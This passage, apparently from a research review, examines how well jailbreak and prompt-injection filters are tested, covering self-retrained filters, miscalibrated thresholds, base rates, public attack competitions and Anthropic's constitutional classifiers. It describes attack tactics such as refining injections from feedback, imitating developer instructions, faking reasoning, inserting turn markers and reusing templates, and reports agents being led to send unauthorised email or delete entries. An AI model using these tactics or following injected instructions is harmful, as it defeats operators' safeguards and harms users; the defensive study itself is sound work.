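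The other 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,674 prompts that JailbreakHub labelled as jailbreaks. They threw out about two thirds, mostly role-play stories that served a single purpose. Most of the remaining templates, like those from JailbreakChat, contained no harmful request, so the team added a different request from research datasets to each.

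The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues ran them through a small model, read the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer, and found 54 more jailbreaks. Those 54 are the only jailbreaks in their dataset that were found in chatbot conversations. They describe their data as real user interactions, but most of the attacks are real templates whose use was simulated. Such attacks are closer to real ones than most synthetic test sets are, but they aren't strictly logged attacks.

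The team trained a filter on the first month of data and tested it on the following nine. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so a score from the first month would have badly underestimated later failures. But after nine months the filter still caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks. In this collection, old attacks resembled new ones closely enough to be useful training data for most of a year.

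### Retraining a filter on its own labels

An operator could keep up with new attacks by paying people to label every week's messages, but this is too expensive. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method:

1. People label one month of messages, and the developer trains a filter on them.
2. The filter labels all messages from the following week.
3. The developer adds these messages to the training set, treats the filter's labels as correct, and trains the filter again.
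4. The new filter labels the next week's messages, and so on.

With thresholds set for a 0.1% false positive rate, the filter the team trained only once missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the period. Retraining the filter each week on its own labels reduced this to 0.3%, the same as retraining it each week on correct labels.

Training a filter on messages it has labelled itself works when attacks change slowly. If a new jailbreak keeps half the phrases of an old one, the filter recognises the old half and labels the whole message a jailbreak. Training on that message teaches the filter the new phrases, so it can later catch a variant that contains only those.

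If an attack has nothing in common with earlier ones, the filter labels it harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained filter on two types of synthetic attack, which programs generate by searching for text that breaks a model. It caught 9% of the 1,600 attacks of one type and 12% of the 1,200 of the other. They believe attacks of this kind are rare in practice, so the test shows that the filter can fail on new attacks but doesn't measure how often users will send them.

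Retraining clearly helps a filter much less when it starts with poor labels. When people labelled only the first week, the self-trained filter caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a filter that was never retrained. At a stricter 0.3% rate, it caught 97.3% and the fixed filter caught 95.5%. The team ran each comparison only once, so these small differences between the two filters may be noise.

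Piet and colleagues suggest a separate check to catch new kinds of attack, one that does not depend on what the jailbreak looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, another model splits the user's message into a template and a harmful request. A program then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and checks the answers. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the template is probably a universal jailbreak. This check caught 40% of one type of program-generated attack and 59% of the other. On the main collection, at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. It can only find an attack after the model has answered, so it is more useful for updating a filter than for blocking a first attempt.

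The 0.3% figure is probably optimistic for real traffic. The 3,000 simulated attacks use only 76 templates, about 40 times each on average, so the retrained filter mostly has to recognise templates it has already seen. The speed of change also depends on the assumption that votes track use, but some people vote for templates they never send, and a determined attacker may keep a good one private.

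The simulated attackers also never adapt to the filter. If the operator retrains it every week, a real attacker has days to find a wording that gets through. The collection leaves out such repeated attempts, along with attacks spread over several messages. Piet and colleagues point out that even an elaborate system such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers does not handle gradual changes in attacks.

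### Thresholds set on tidy data

A filter usually scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold at the score that only 5% of a sample of harmless inputs exceed. The false positive rate on that sample is then 5%, but it can be quite different on other harmless inputs.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four open chat models. Four look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. The team set each threshold for 5% false positives using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from the Vicuna demo, depending on the chat model. On harmless WildChat messages, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the 5% target.

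With only 200 prompts, chance alone could produce a false positive rate of up to about 9%, so the smallest overshoots, such as HiddenDetect flagging 5.2% of WildChat messages on one model, mean little. But most combinations exceeded 9% on the Vicuna messages, and setting MTK's threshold with 200 of those messages gave fewer false positives than setting it with 200 Dolly prompts. The type of prompt therefore mattered as well as the number, because Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' messages and made the threshold too low for real traffic.

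Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. On Llama 2, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types, but it also flagged 23.6% of the Vicuna messages. With a threshold set on real users' messages, it flagged 5.4% of the Vicuna messages and caught 57.0% of attacks.

AUROC, the usual summary score for detectors, doesn't show this. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one type of attack but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the 5% setting. This can happen when the attacks have similar scores. If they all score higher than about 92% of harmless messages, but the threshold is higher than 95% of harmless messages, nearly every attack gets through.

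MTK compares each message with a bank of examples, so an operator can try to fix such a gap by adding examples of the missed attack. On Llama 3, this raised the share caught from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven attack types fell from 78.5% to between 73% and 76%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the targeted attack and cut the average for the others from 47% to less than 14%. An operator who updates a filter with newly logged attacks therefore has to retest it on the old ones.

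Tehabsim and colleagues used both published jailbreaks, mostly from research, and harmless messages from real users. Many developers could do the same, because harmless messages are plentiful and much less dangerous to share than working attacks. An operator with no attack logs can still correct a threshold by recording harmless messages. The main limits are that all four chat models are small and old, and that the messages come from only two public sources.

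*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found the same problem in three released prompt-injection detectors. With each detector's threshold set for 1% false positives on a standard dataset of prompts, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables in another dataset, and the two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 14.5% and 2.7%.

A threshold for flagging hijacked AI agents can become useless when an agent gets a new tool. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, and flag sessions in which a prompt injection took over the agent. They trained several detectors on a synthetic benchmark, then hid the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new. One detector's false positive rate rose from 19.2%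 to 65.7%, and another's from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the second detector's rate between about 5% and 7%.

No such fix helped the detectors on a different benchmark, AgentDojo. After training on the other benchmark, every detector ranked AgentDojo's sessions no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of them had reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues both trained and tested it on AgentDojo. It could score that high by learning five fixed phrases, which occur in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of its harmless ones, but a real attacker has no reason to use those phrases. A language model that wasn't trained on either benchmark reached 0.93 by judging whether each action served the user's request. AgentDojo's attacks are also synthetic, so these results don't measure how any of the detectors would do on logged attacks.

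### What happens when attacks are rare

PromptGuard, an earlier jailbreak filter from Meta, caught 87% of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected, at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, if an operator ran it on a million messages, 100 of which were attacks, it would catch 87 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless messages.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attacks.

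| Attacks per million messages | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 870 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 17,500 | 15,225 | 9,825 | 61% |
| 166,000 | 144,420 | 8,340 | 95% |

The row with 17,500 attacks uses the share of jailbreaks among the Vicuna messages from spring 2023. The last row uses the share in the collection by Piet and colleagues, where about one message in six is an attack. For an operator with 100 attacks per million messages, more than 99% of PromptGuard's alarms would be wrong, even though nearly all of them would be right in that collection.

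In general, if π is the share of messages that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are true = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

With 100 attacks per million messages and *d* = 87%, *f* must be about 0.0087%, or one false alarm in 11,500 harmless messages, for half of the alarms to be true. Confirming such a low rate would take many more harmless messages than the 19,650 that Piet and colleagues used. The filter would raise fewer than two false alarms on average in that set, so one more or less would change the estimate greatly.

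How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with an alarm. If people review every alarm, the 87 real ones will probably be hard to find among 10,000 false ones. If the system asks the user to rephrase, 1% of harmless messages get an annoying reply, which may be acceptable. A threshold set on tidy data makes both cases worse. If the false positive rate in deployment is 3% instead of 1%, there are about 30,000 false alarms.

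Tests of agent detectors mostly ignore how common attacks are in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the eleven varied that share. For one of their own detectors, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, they calculated that only 7.6% of alarms would be true if 2% of sessions were hijacked. That figure would rise to 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and fall to 3.9% if they were all difficult cases that the detector easily confuses with attacks. The 2% is an assumption, since they did not measure how often criminals hijack deployed agents.

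### Whether the missed attacks work

If filters mainly missed clumsy attacks that would fail against the model anyway, a high false negative rate would be less worrying.

Biswas checked this with 210 prompt injections, each an instruction at the end of an email or table. He gave all of them to two small open models without a filter, recorded which ones worked, and compared the results with what the three detectors had caught. 41% of the injections worked on one model and 43% on the other.

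The missed attacks succeeded about as often as the caught ones. For the two larger detectors, the success rate was 38% to 44% among missed attacks and 37% to 46% among caught ones. For the smallest detector, it was 42% to 44% among missed attacks and 18% to 27% among caught ones, but that detector caught only 11 attacks, of which two or three succeeded. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, but they are wide because there were so few attacks, and a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

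The two larger detectors let through 53% to 68% of the injections that worked, and the smallest let through at least 97%. For instance, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt-Guard-2 missed 56% of all injections, and 44% of those it missed worked on the larger model. Multiplying these percentages gives a failure rate of about 25% for the whole system, compared with 41% without a detector.

Jailbreaks give weaker evidence on the same point. Of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' retrained filter missed, 57% drew a harmful answer from the model, but the paper does not give the matching figure for those the filter caught.

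Biswas also found that the detectors respond more to harmful content than to instructions being hidden in a document. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 22% of the injections that planted scams or misinformation, but 69% of those that hijacked the model with harmless-sounding instructions, such as to answer in another language. An attacker can do damage with a polite instruction, so a filter that depends on harmful wording may miss serious attacks.

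This dependence often raises test scores. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety benchmarks rely on overtly alarming wording that real attackers seldom use, so their scores overstate how safe models are. The templates in the collection by Piet and colleagues came from real users, but most of the harmful requests inside them came from research datasets. Some of the high catch rates on that collection may therefore reflect filters recognising the requests rather than the jailbreaks around them.

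## Public attack competitions and their records of every attempt

Jailbreak collections mostly contain finished attacks, because people usually post a template only after it has worked, and the failed drafts are lost. In a public attack competition, an organiser puts a system online, invites people to break it and stores every attempt, including the failures. Researchers can use these records to measure how much trying again helps.

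Competition records fall between synthetic test sets and attacks on deployed products. The players are trying to make a running system fail, and nobody scripts what they send. But the system has no real users, and the organisers choose the goal, the rewards and how much feedback players get on each attempt.

### Four competitions

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a competition built around a simulated email assistant. Players wrote an email containing a prompt injection and tried to make the assistant send an unauthorised message when its user asked about the inbox. The assistant ran on one of two models, Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, behind one of these defences:

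- a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production
- a language model acting as a judge
- TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that it has switched tasks
- spotlighting, which marks the emails as untrusted text
- all of them at once

Players knew which defence they faced but never saw the assistant's reply, and the website showed them only which steps of the attack had worked. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and a second phase with stronger defences followed that spring.

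*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long competition with $171,800 in prizes. Players attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as an assistant with access to medical records. They could chat with the agent or plant instructions in material it would read. They saw its replies, and an automated judge quickly ruled on each claimed success.

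Gandalf is a browser game from Lakera, an AI security company, in which a model guards a password. A player who extracts the password moves up a level. Players see every reply, along with a hint about the level's defence. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses five weeks of play in autumn 2024, when the game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks.

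Lakera's later game, Agent Breaker, has ten simulated applications, including a travel planner and a code reviewer. Each player attacked one of seven models and received a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt. Scores above 75 counted as successes. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues used a trial of this game to build a benchmark called b3 (*Breaking Agent Backbones*, 2025).

| Competition | Players | Attempts | Success per attempt | Success per player, team or session |
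|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621, in 292 teams | 370,724 | 0.8% | 17% to 60% of teams, depending on the defence |
| Agent competition | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 3.4% | 12.7% of sessions |
| Gandalf | 15,448 | 279,675 | very roughly 5% to 11% | 26% to 62% of players beat the first defended level and 0.4% to 1.0% the last, depending on the task |
| Agent Breaker | 947 | 194,331, without duplicates | 5.6% | 11.5 successes per player on average |

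The rates per attempt are the published total of successes divided by the published total of attempts, except for Gandalf, where the range is estimated from the average number of levels solved. The team rates for LLMail-Inject apply to one task and one model. The rows do not rank the competitions by difficulty, because the competitions define attempts and successes differently.

### Rare successes and frequent winners

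At the 0.8% success rate per attempt in LLMail-Inject, the retry formula gives an attacker a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The average team made about 1,270 attempts across all the tasks. A developer who saw only the 0.8% might therefore overestimate how safe the assistant was.

The most complex task was to steal a profit figure from another email. Against GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 44% got past TaskTracker and 32% got past the judge. With all the defences running at once, 17% succeeded. Teams chose what to attack, so those who tried the combined defences were probably stronger than average.

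Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer these team rates to the rate per attempt, which depends on where players spent their time. For example, a team that fails 900 times at one task and then solves ten others with the same email lowers the per-attempt rate for the first task and raises it for the other ten.

Teams that eventually succeeded failed an average of 89 times before their first success against the classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the judge. A defence that lets the same share of teams through but requires six times as many attempts is clearly better, especially if the operator suspends accounts.

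Gandalf was easier at the start. In its general chatbot task, players who beat an undefended model needed 1.4 or 1.5 prompts on average. A one-sentence instruction to keep the password secret raised this to between 4 and 7, depending on the model, and a long, detailed instruction raised it to between 28 and 35. These averages again exclude players who gave up. A session ends when the player stops playing, so a "failure" may mean that the defence worked or that the player got bored.

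The last level combined three defences that every player who reached it had already beaten separately, but in the general task only 2.9% of those players beat the combination. Combining defences also blocks more harmless messages. The combined Gandalf defence wrongly blocked between 26% and 42% of 60 legitimate but deliberately borderline prompts, depending on the model. In *LLMail-Inject*, all the detectors together flagged 10% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary office emails.

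### What a player learns from a failed attempt

The LLMail-Inject website reported separately whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the defence had missed it, whether the assistant had called its email tool, and whether the recipient and content were right. A player could use this to work through the problem in stages:

1. Send a first attempt. The report shows that the assistant retrieved the email but the defence caught it.
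2. Change the wording and leave the rest alone. The email now gets past the defence, but the assistant ignores the instruction.
3. Keep the wording that passed and make the request look more like part of the user's task. The assistant calls the tool but gets the recipient wrong.
4. Fix the recipient, then try the finished email on another model or defence.

Seeing which parts of an attack worked can reduce the number of attempts a player needs. Suppose an attack has to get three things right, and a random variation has a 10% chance of getting each one right. A player who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 1,000 attempts on average, because all three have to be right in the same attempt. If the player can also see which parts worked and keep them, each part takes about ten attempts, or 30 in total.

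The real saving was smaller because the parts interfered with each other. In the first phase, the assistant called the tool for about 19% of the emails that a defence caught but only 4% of those that no defence caught. An email that hides its instruction well enough to fool a detector may also hide it from the model. (This comparison exaggerates the conflict somewhat. Some undetected emails were harmless probes, and every email sent against spotlighting counted as undetected, since spotlighting doesn't flag anything.)

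Players of the other three games got more feedback. In Gandalf, a refusal can show whether the model or a filter blocked the prompt, since the filter returns a fixed message, and the player needs to change the prompt differently in each case. In Agent Breaker, a player whose score rises from 20 to 45 knows that the last change helped, even though the attack still failed.

Teams often reused attacks that worked. Only 208,095 of the 461,640 submissions in both phases of LLMail-Inject were distinct, because teams tried the same email against several models and defences. Teammates could also share what they found.

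### Learning or more tries

Attackers can succeed much more often just by making more attempts. Zou and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, unchanged, against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in close to 100%. The retry formula predicts about the same result, since ten independent attempts at 20% each give an 89% chance of at least one success, and ten at 40% give over 99%.

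That replay used only attacks that had worked before, though, so players had already learned how to make them work. The replay shows how little more an attacker needs once a stock of working attacks exists.

The Gandalf records suggest that most winners also needed their retries. Pfister and colleagues took attacks that had beaten all the defences and simulated a rule that ends a session after three flagged prompts. With the combined defence, the rule would have stopped 75% of them, because the players had already had three prompts flagged before the winning one. A real attacker could open another account, but that would take time or money. The result doesn't show whether the players learned from their earlier prompts or had just been unlucky with them.

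In LLMail-Inject, the number of failed attempts before a team's first success varied widely. Abdelnabi and colleagues report an average of 89 against the classifier, with a standard deviation of 426. The figures are 159 and 519 for TaskTracker, and 506 and 948 for the judge. If every attempt had the same chance of success, each standard deviation would be about equal to its average. A few teams must have needed thousands of attempts, and a typical team probably needed far fewer than the average.

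So a single success rate for every attempt describes these attackers badly. The spread wouldn't be explained by every team improving at the same steady pace either, because that would make the counts more alike. Some teams must have started a task with much better chances than others, either because they were more skilled or had a working email from another task.

Two other results suggest that players improved with practice. OpenAI's o3 joined the agent competition late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it, presumably because players had been practising on other models. In LLMail-Inject, teams failed 157 times on average before beating the classifier when the inbox contained two emails, but only about 50 times in each of the three other settings. They may have learned on the two-email task first, but that task was also the hardest against GPT-4o-mini,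 so the gap could reflect difficulty instead.

Separating the effects of learning and repetition would require an experiment that randomly assigns players to receive feedback or none. None of the four competitions did this. Gandalf randomised the model, the task and the order of some defences, but every player saw the replies. On the present evidence, both learning and repetition matter, but how much each contributes is unknown.

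### How simple the winning attacks were

Many of the winning attacks needed no programming or mathematics. One successful LLMail-Inject email reads like a chatty note from a colleague offering pizza and beer in return for a favour. In the agent competition, one of the most common methods was to imitate the developer's instructions. Other methods were to fake the model's private reasoning or to announce that a new session had begun. Players found all of these attacks by writing ordinary text and seeing what happened.

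Attacks written in simple text can still require specialist knowledge. The top LLMail-Inject teams often inserted the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, which most people have never heard of. Some combined these markers with several languages, disguised characters or invented conversations about the email. Phi-3 often followed direct instructions, but attacks on GPT-4o-mini had to make the request look like part of its task.

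The strongest attacks were also rare. Bazinska and colleagues selected 210 Agent Breaker attacks, about 0.1% of the total, for their benchmark. These attacks scored an average of 0.56 across models on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attacks they released publicly averaged 0.18. Very few players found an attack that worked nearly everywhere, though most of those who made many attempts found one that worked once.

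The competitions therefore partly support the claim that real attackers succeed through many attempts with small changes and little expertise. They show that participants normally made many attempts and that plain language was often enough. They provide less evidence about the size of the changes or the skill of the winners. For instance, the average of 31 successes per participant in the agent competition could come from everyone doing moderately well or from a small group of experts achieving most of the successes. The LLMail-Inject records include team numbers and times, so researchers could measure how much each email differed from the team's previous one.

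### Attacks that work on other models

Zou and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one product and use it on another, where the first recorded attempt may look like a lucky guess.

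Most attacks in that competition were specific to one model and one scenario, but some were templates that could be reused by pasting in a new request. One template, which someone without any skill could copy, got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of the scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%, with a single message.

The LLMail-Inject attacks also carried over to new tasks. With their text unchanged, they succeeded on GPT-4o 58% of the time in an email assistant and 37% in a simple coding agent. When a language model rewrote them for other goals, they succeeded 28% of the time at making an agent upload a file and 45% at making it delete a calendar entry.

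Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract twelve families of technique from the successful attacks logged in the second phase, then use them to write 500 synthetic attacks. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A developer could use such attacks to test for variants that no player sent, but they provide little evidence of what a persistent attacker would achieve because they were written without feedback from the target.

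### From log to benchmark

A competition log contains junk, duplicates and hundreds of thousands of failures, so organisers select from it.

For b3, Bazinska and colleagues sent each of the 10,935 successful attacks to all seven models in the game. They averaged each attack's scores across the models and kept the seven best attacks for each of ten applications at each of three defence levels, 210 in total. Averaging favours attacks that work on many models. An attack that always beats one model and never the other six scores about 0.14 and is unlikely to be selected, even if a buyer wants to use that model.

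Zou and colleagues instead filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each pairing of scenario and model. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, the maximum was 4,840, and the final sample had 4,700. Players had therefore found several attacks that passed the stricter judge for almost every pairing.

Abdelnabi and colleagues removed repeated emails from the LLMail-Inject data and provided subsets of different difficulty. About 29,000 distinct emails made the assistant call its tool, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defence.

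All three procedures make a harder test, which is useful for finding weaknesses, but they remove information needed to forecast deployment failures. The selected sets omit failed attempts and how often each email was sent, so an email that teams sent 500 times counts the same as one they sent once. The resulting success rates therefore don't measure the chance that a random attack succeeds. The first-phase emails triggered the tool about 11% of the time in the competition, while the replay on GPT-4o gave 58%. The replay had no detector to get past and almost certainly used emails that had already worked on another model.

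Lakera keeps the strongest b3 attacks private, and Zou and colleagues planned to run their benchmark as a private leaderboard. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test and for criminals to copy the attacks, but a developer who downloads the public b3 attacks gets a much weaker set.

### Do the rankings change?

Attacks replayed from competitions produce much higher failure rates than the usual synthetic benchmarks. AgentDojo, which uses telltale fixed phrases, is a typical synthetic benchmark. SecAlign is a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection.

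| Model | Success rate on AgentDojo | Success rate of replayed LLMail-Inject attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | under 5% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | at most 0.2% | 22.8% |

GPT-4o is the weakest of the three models on both tests and GPT-5 is apparently the strongest. As far as three models can show, the synthetic benchmark, AgentDojo, ranks the models correctly, and a buyer relying on it would have picked well. But GPT-4o looks at least 100 times as vulnerable as GPT-5 on AgentDojo and only about two and a half times as vulnerable on the replayed attacks, so AgentDojo gave a badly misleading idea of how safe GPT-5 was. The attacks, tasks and selection rules all differ between the two tests, so human authorship alone may not explain the gap.

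Bazinska and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the attacks' wording. They had GPT-4.1 adapt the players' attacks to ten new applications and then back to the original ones, which produced machine-rewritten attacks on the same targets as the human originals. The two sets of attacks gave model rankings with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 means identical orders and random orders average 0.

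They report that a correlation of 0.57 beats about 90% of random orders. That percentage matches a comparison of only seven models, whereas with the 34 models in the full benchmark, 0.57 would beat practically all random orders. With seven models, a correlation of 0.57 is weak evidence of either agreement or disagreement. Other changes to the selection, such as tripling the number of attacks, mostly preserved the ranking, and the quality of the attacks made the most difference.

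Two benchmarks built from competition records can also disagree. Bazinska and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering made most models safer, but not the smallest ones. Zou and colleagues found a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini. The b3 benchmark covers newer models and single model calls, while the agent competition involved whole conversations, so each result may be right for its own setting.

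### Old logs against new attackers

The two phases of LLMail-Inject allow a rare test of whether recorded attacks predict later ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the same detectors on the attacks that had made the assistant call its tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second.

| Detector | First-phase attacks missed | Second-phase attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 39.6% | 57.5% |
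| Text classifier, updated | 32.2% | 51.3% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The updated classifier missed about a third of the attacks in the first-phase log but half of the next batch, so a developer relying on the log would have underestimated its miss rate. The judge's miss rate rose about sixfold from a very low base. TaskTracker did better on the later attacks, perhaps because the hardened assistant forced players to use more forceful attacks, which left clearer traces in the assistant's internal activity. The text classifiers were the weakest detectors in both phases, but the judge, which was the best on the first-phase log, fell behind two versions of TaskTracker on the later attacks.

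The organisers deliberately made the second phase different by blocking close paraphrases of first-phase attacks and changing several defences at once, so the shift was probably larger than would normally occur over a few months. They also report that no team in the second phase beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences running, though fewer teams took part than in the first.

An old attack log is a static test, even when people wrote every attack in it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), most defences with reported attack success rates near zero on static tests failed against adaptive attackers, and human participants succeeded in every scenario.

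### Players and criminals

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, object to using data from such games. They argue that players write prompts to solve puzzles, such as making a model print a set phrase, while criminals want to steal data or deceive people. A filter that learns the game's patterns could give its operator a false sense of security.

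They name two older games, HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, but the objection also applies to parts of the newer ones. Players of Gandalf try to extract a password, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their results generalise. In one of the ten Agent Breaker applications, players try to make a chatbot talk only about Winnie the Pooh.

Le and colleagues used a program in which GPT-4o wrote and refined prompts to produce their own 159 test attacks. These replaced attacks by puzzle-solvers but had no criminal motive behind them either, so the paper doesn't test the objection against criminal attacks.

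A competition can show what criminals could do even if its players have no criminal motives. If several hundred people with ordinary tools can make an email assistant leak a figure from the inbox, somebody who wants that figure can do it too. Newer competitions also set more realistic goals, including planting phishing links, stealing witness details and opening other people's medical records. Competition attacks can also be hard to recognize as game prompts, since Microsoft's production classifier missed at least a third of those from LLMail-Inject.

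This reply supports using the competitions as evidence that attacks are possible, but gives much less support for using them to predict how often each kind of attack will occur. Players choose methods that suit the scoring. LLMail-Inject rewarded teams for solving a task early, while the agent competition paid partly for the number of successful breaks, which encourages players to reuse one good template as widely as they can. A criminal, by contrast, has no reason to attack 44 different scenarios. For the weighted sum of deployment failures, a competition can help estimate the success rate of each attack type, but the shares must come from other sources.

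Competition players may have been more persistent than real attackers because they faced no penalty for failed attempts, such as a suspended account or a call to the police. But they may also have been less persistent, because the prize money in the agent competition was less than $3 per successful attack. Many players presumably took part for fun or reputation, while a criminal who expects to earn thousands from one stolen document could have reason to keep trying for much longer.

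## A filter trained on synthetic attacks and tested by people

Competition players often beat defences that had done well against synthetic attacks. Synthetic attacks may be unsuitable for building defences, or they may only be a poor final test of them. Work by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, helps distinguish these explanations because it trained filters mostly on synthetic data and then paid people to attack them.

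The filters are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, here meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in the field.

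### From written rules to filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they made the first filters:

1. The team writes a "constitution", which lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, it allows explaining school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for the categories on both lists.
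3. Programs vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. In some versions, a model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The team trains two filters on the results, together with harmless text from contractors. One filter reads the user's message. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

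Adding examples made from the allowed list improved the filters' robustness by more than 40%, probably because a filter that misclassifies school chemistry as weapons work needs a lax threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users.

The synthetic data draw on human attacks. Many of the disguises came from published jailbreaks, and the synthetic test set included attacks that Anthropic's own red team had found while testing prototypes.

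### Three kinds of evidence

| Version | Synthetic attacks that succeeded | Human attackers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | – | 183 people, about 4,700 hours, no universal jailbreak | about 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | 4.4%, compared with 86% without filters | – | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Public demo, February 2025 | – | about 3,700 hours, one universal jailbreak | – |
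| Successor, January 2026 | – | about 1,700 hours, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% |

None of the rows is complete, so the synthetic and human results can't be compared directly for any one version.

To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with one method. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused 44% of traffic, which makes it useless as a product, so the result shows only that a very strict filter can resist people. The testers also found a software error that a synthetic test of the filters alone would have missed. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because the error let users keep reading briefly after the filter had flagged an answer.

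The improved version covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, says it was tested on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues ran the filters on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the filters blocked 3.4% that Claude itself had not refused.

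Anthropic then put a protected version of Claude online for a week and invited the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. If the demo had ended on the fifth day, its results would have looked as good as the prototype's.

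Anthropic later estimated that the four winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Only 339 participants had got past the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than four in 339.

### Where the synthetic score was right and where it wasn't

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the messages that people had sent to the prototype. These messages succeeded about 14% of the time on Claude with only its normal safety training, and 0.5% of the time with both filters added. The filters stopped about 96% of the human attacks that would otherwise have worked, nearly the same as the 95% in the synthetic test. The two figures come from different versions of the filters and different pass marks, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests the synthetic test was a reasonable guide to how much the filters reduce the success rate of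 single messages.

Without filters, 86% of the synthetic attacks worked but only 14% of the human ones. The team had discarded synthetic attacks that failed on a model without safety training, while the human sample included many messages in which the disguise had spoiled the question.

The synthetic test was a worse guide to universal jailbreaks. No single disguise got answers to all ten of the test's questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the filters would also stop universal jailbreaks. But participants in the public demo found a universal jailbreak within a week. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the demo used the same filters as the synthetic test, so this comparison is also loose.

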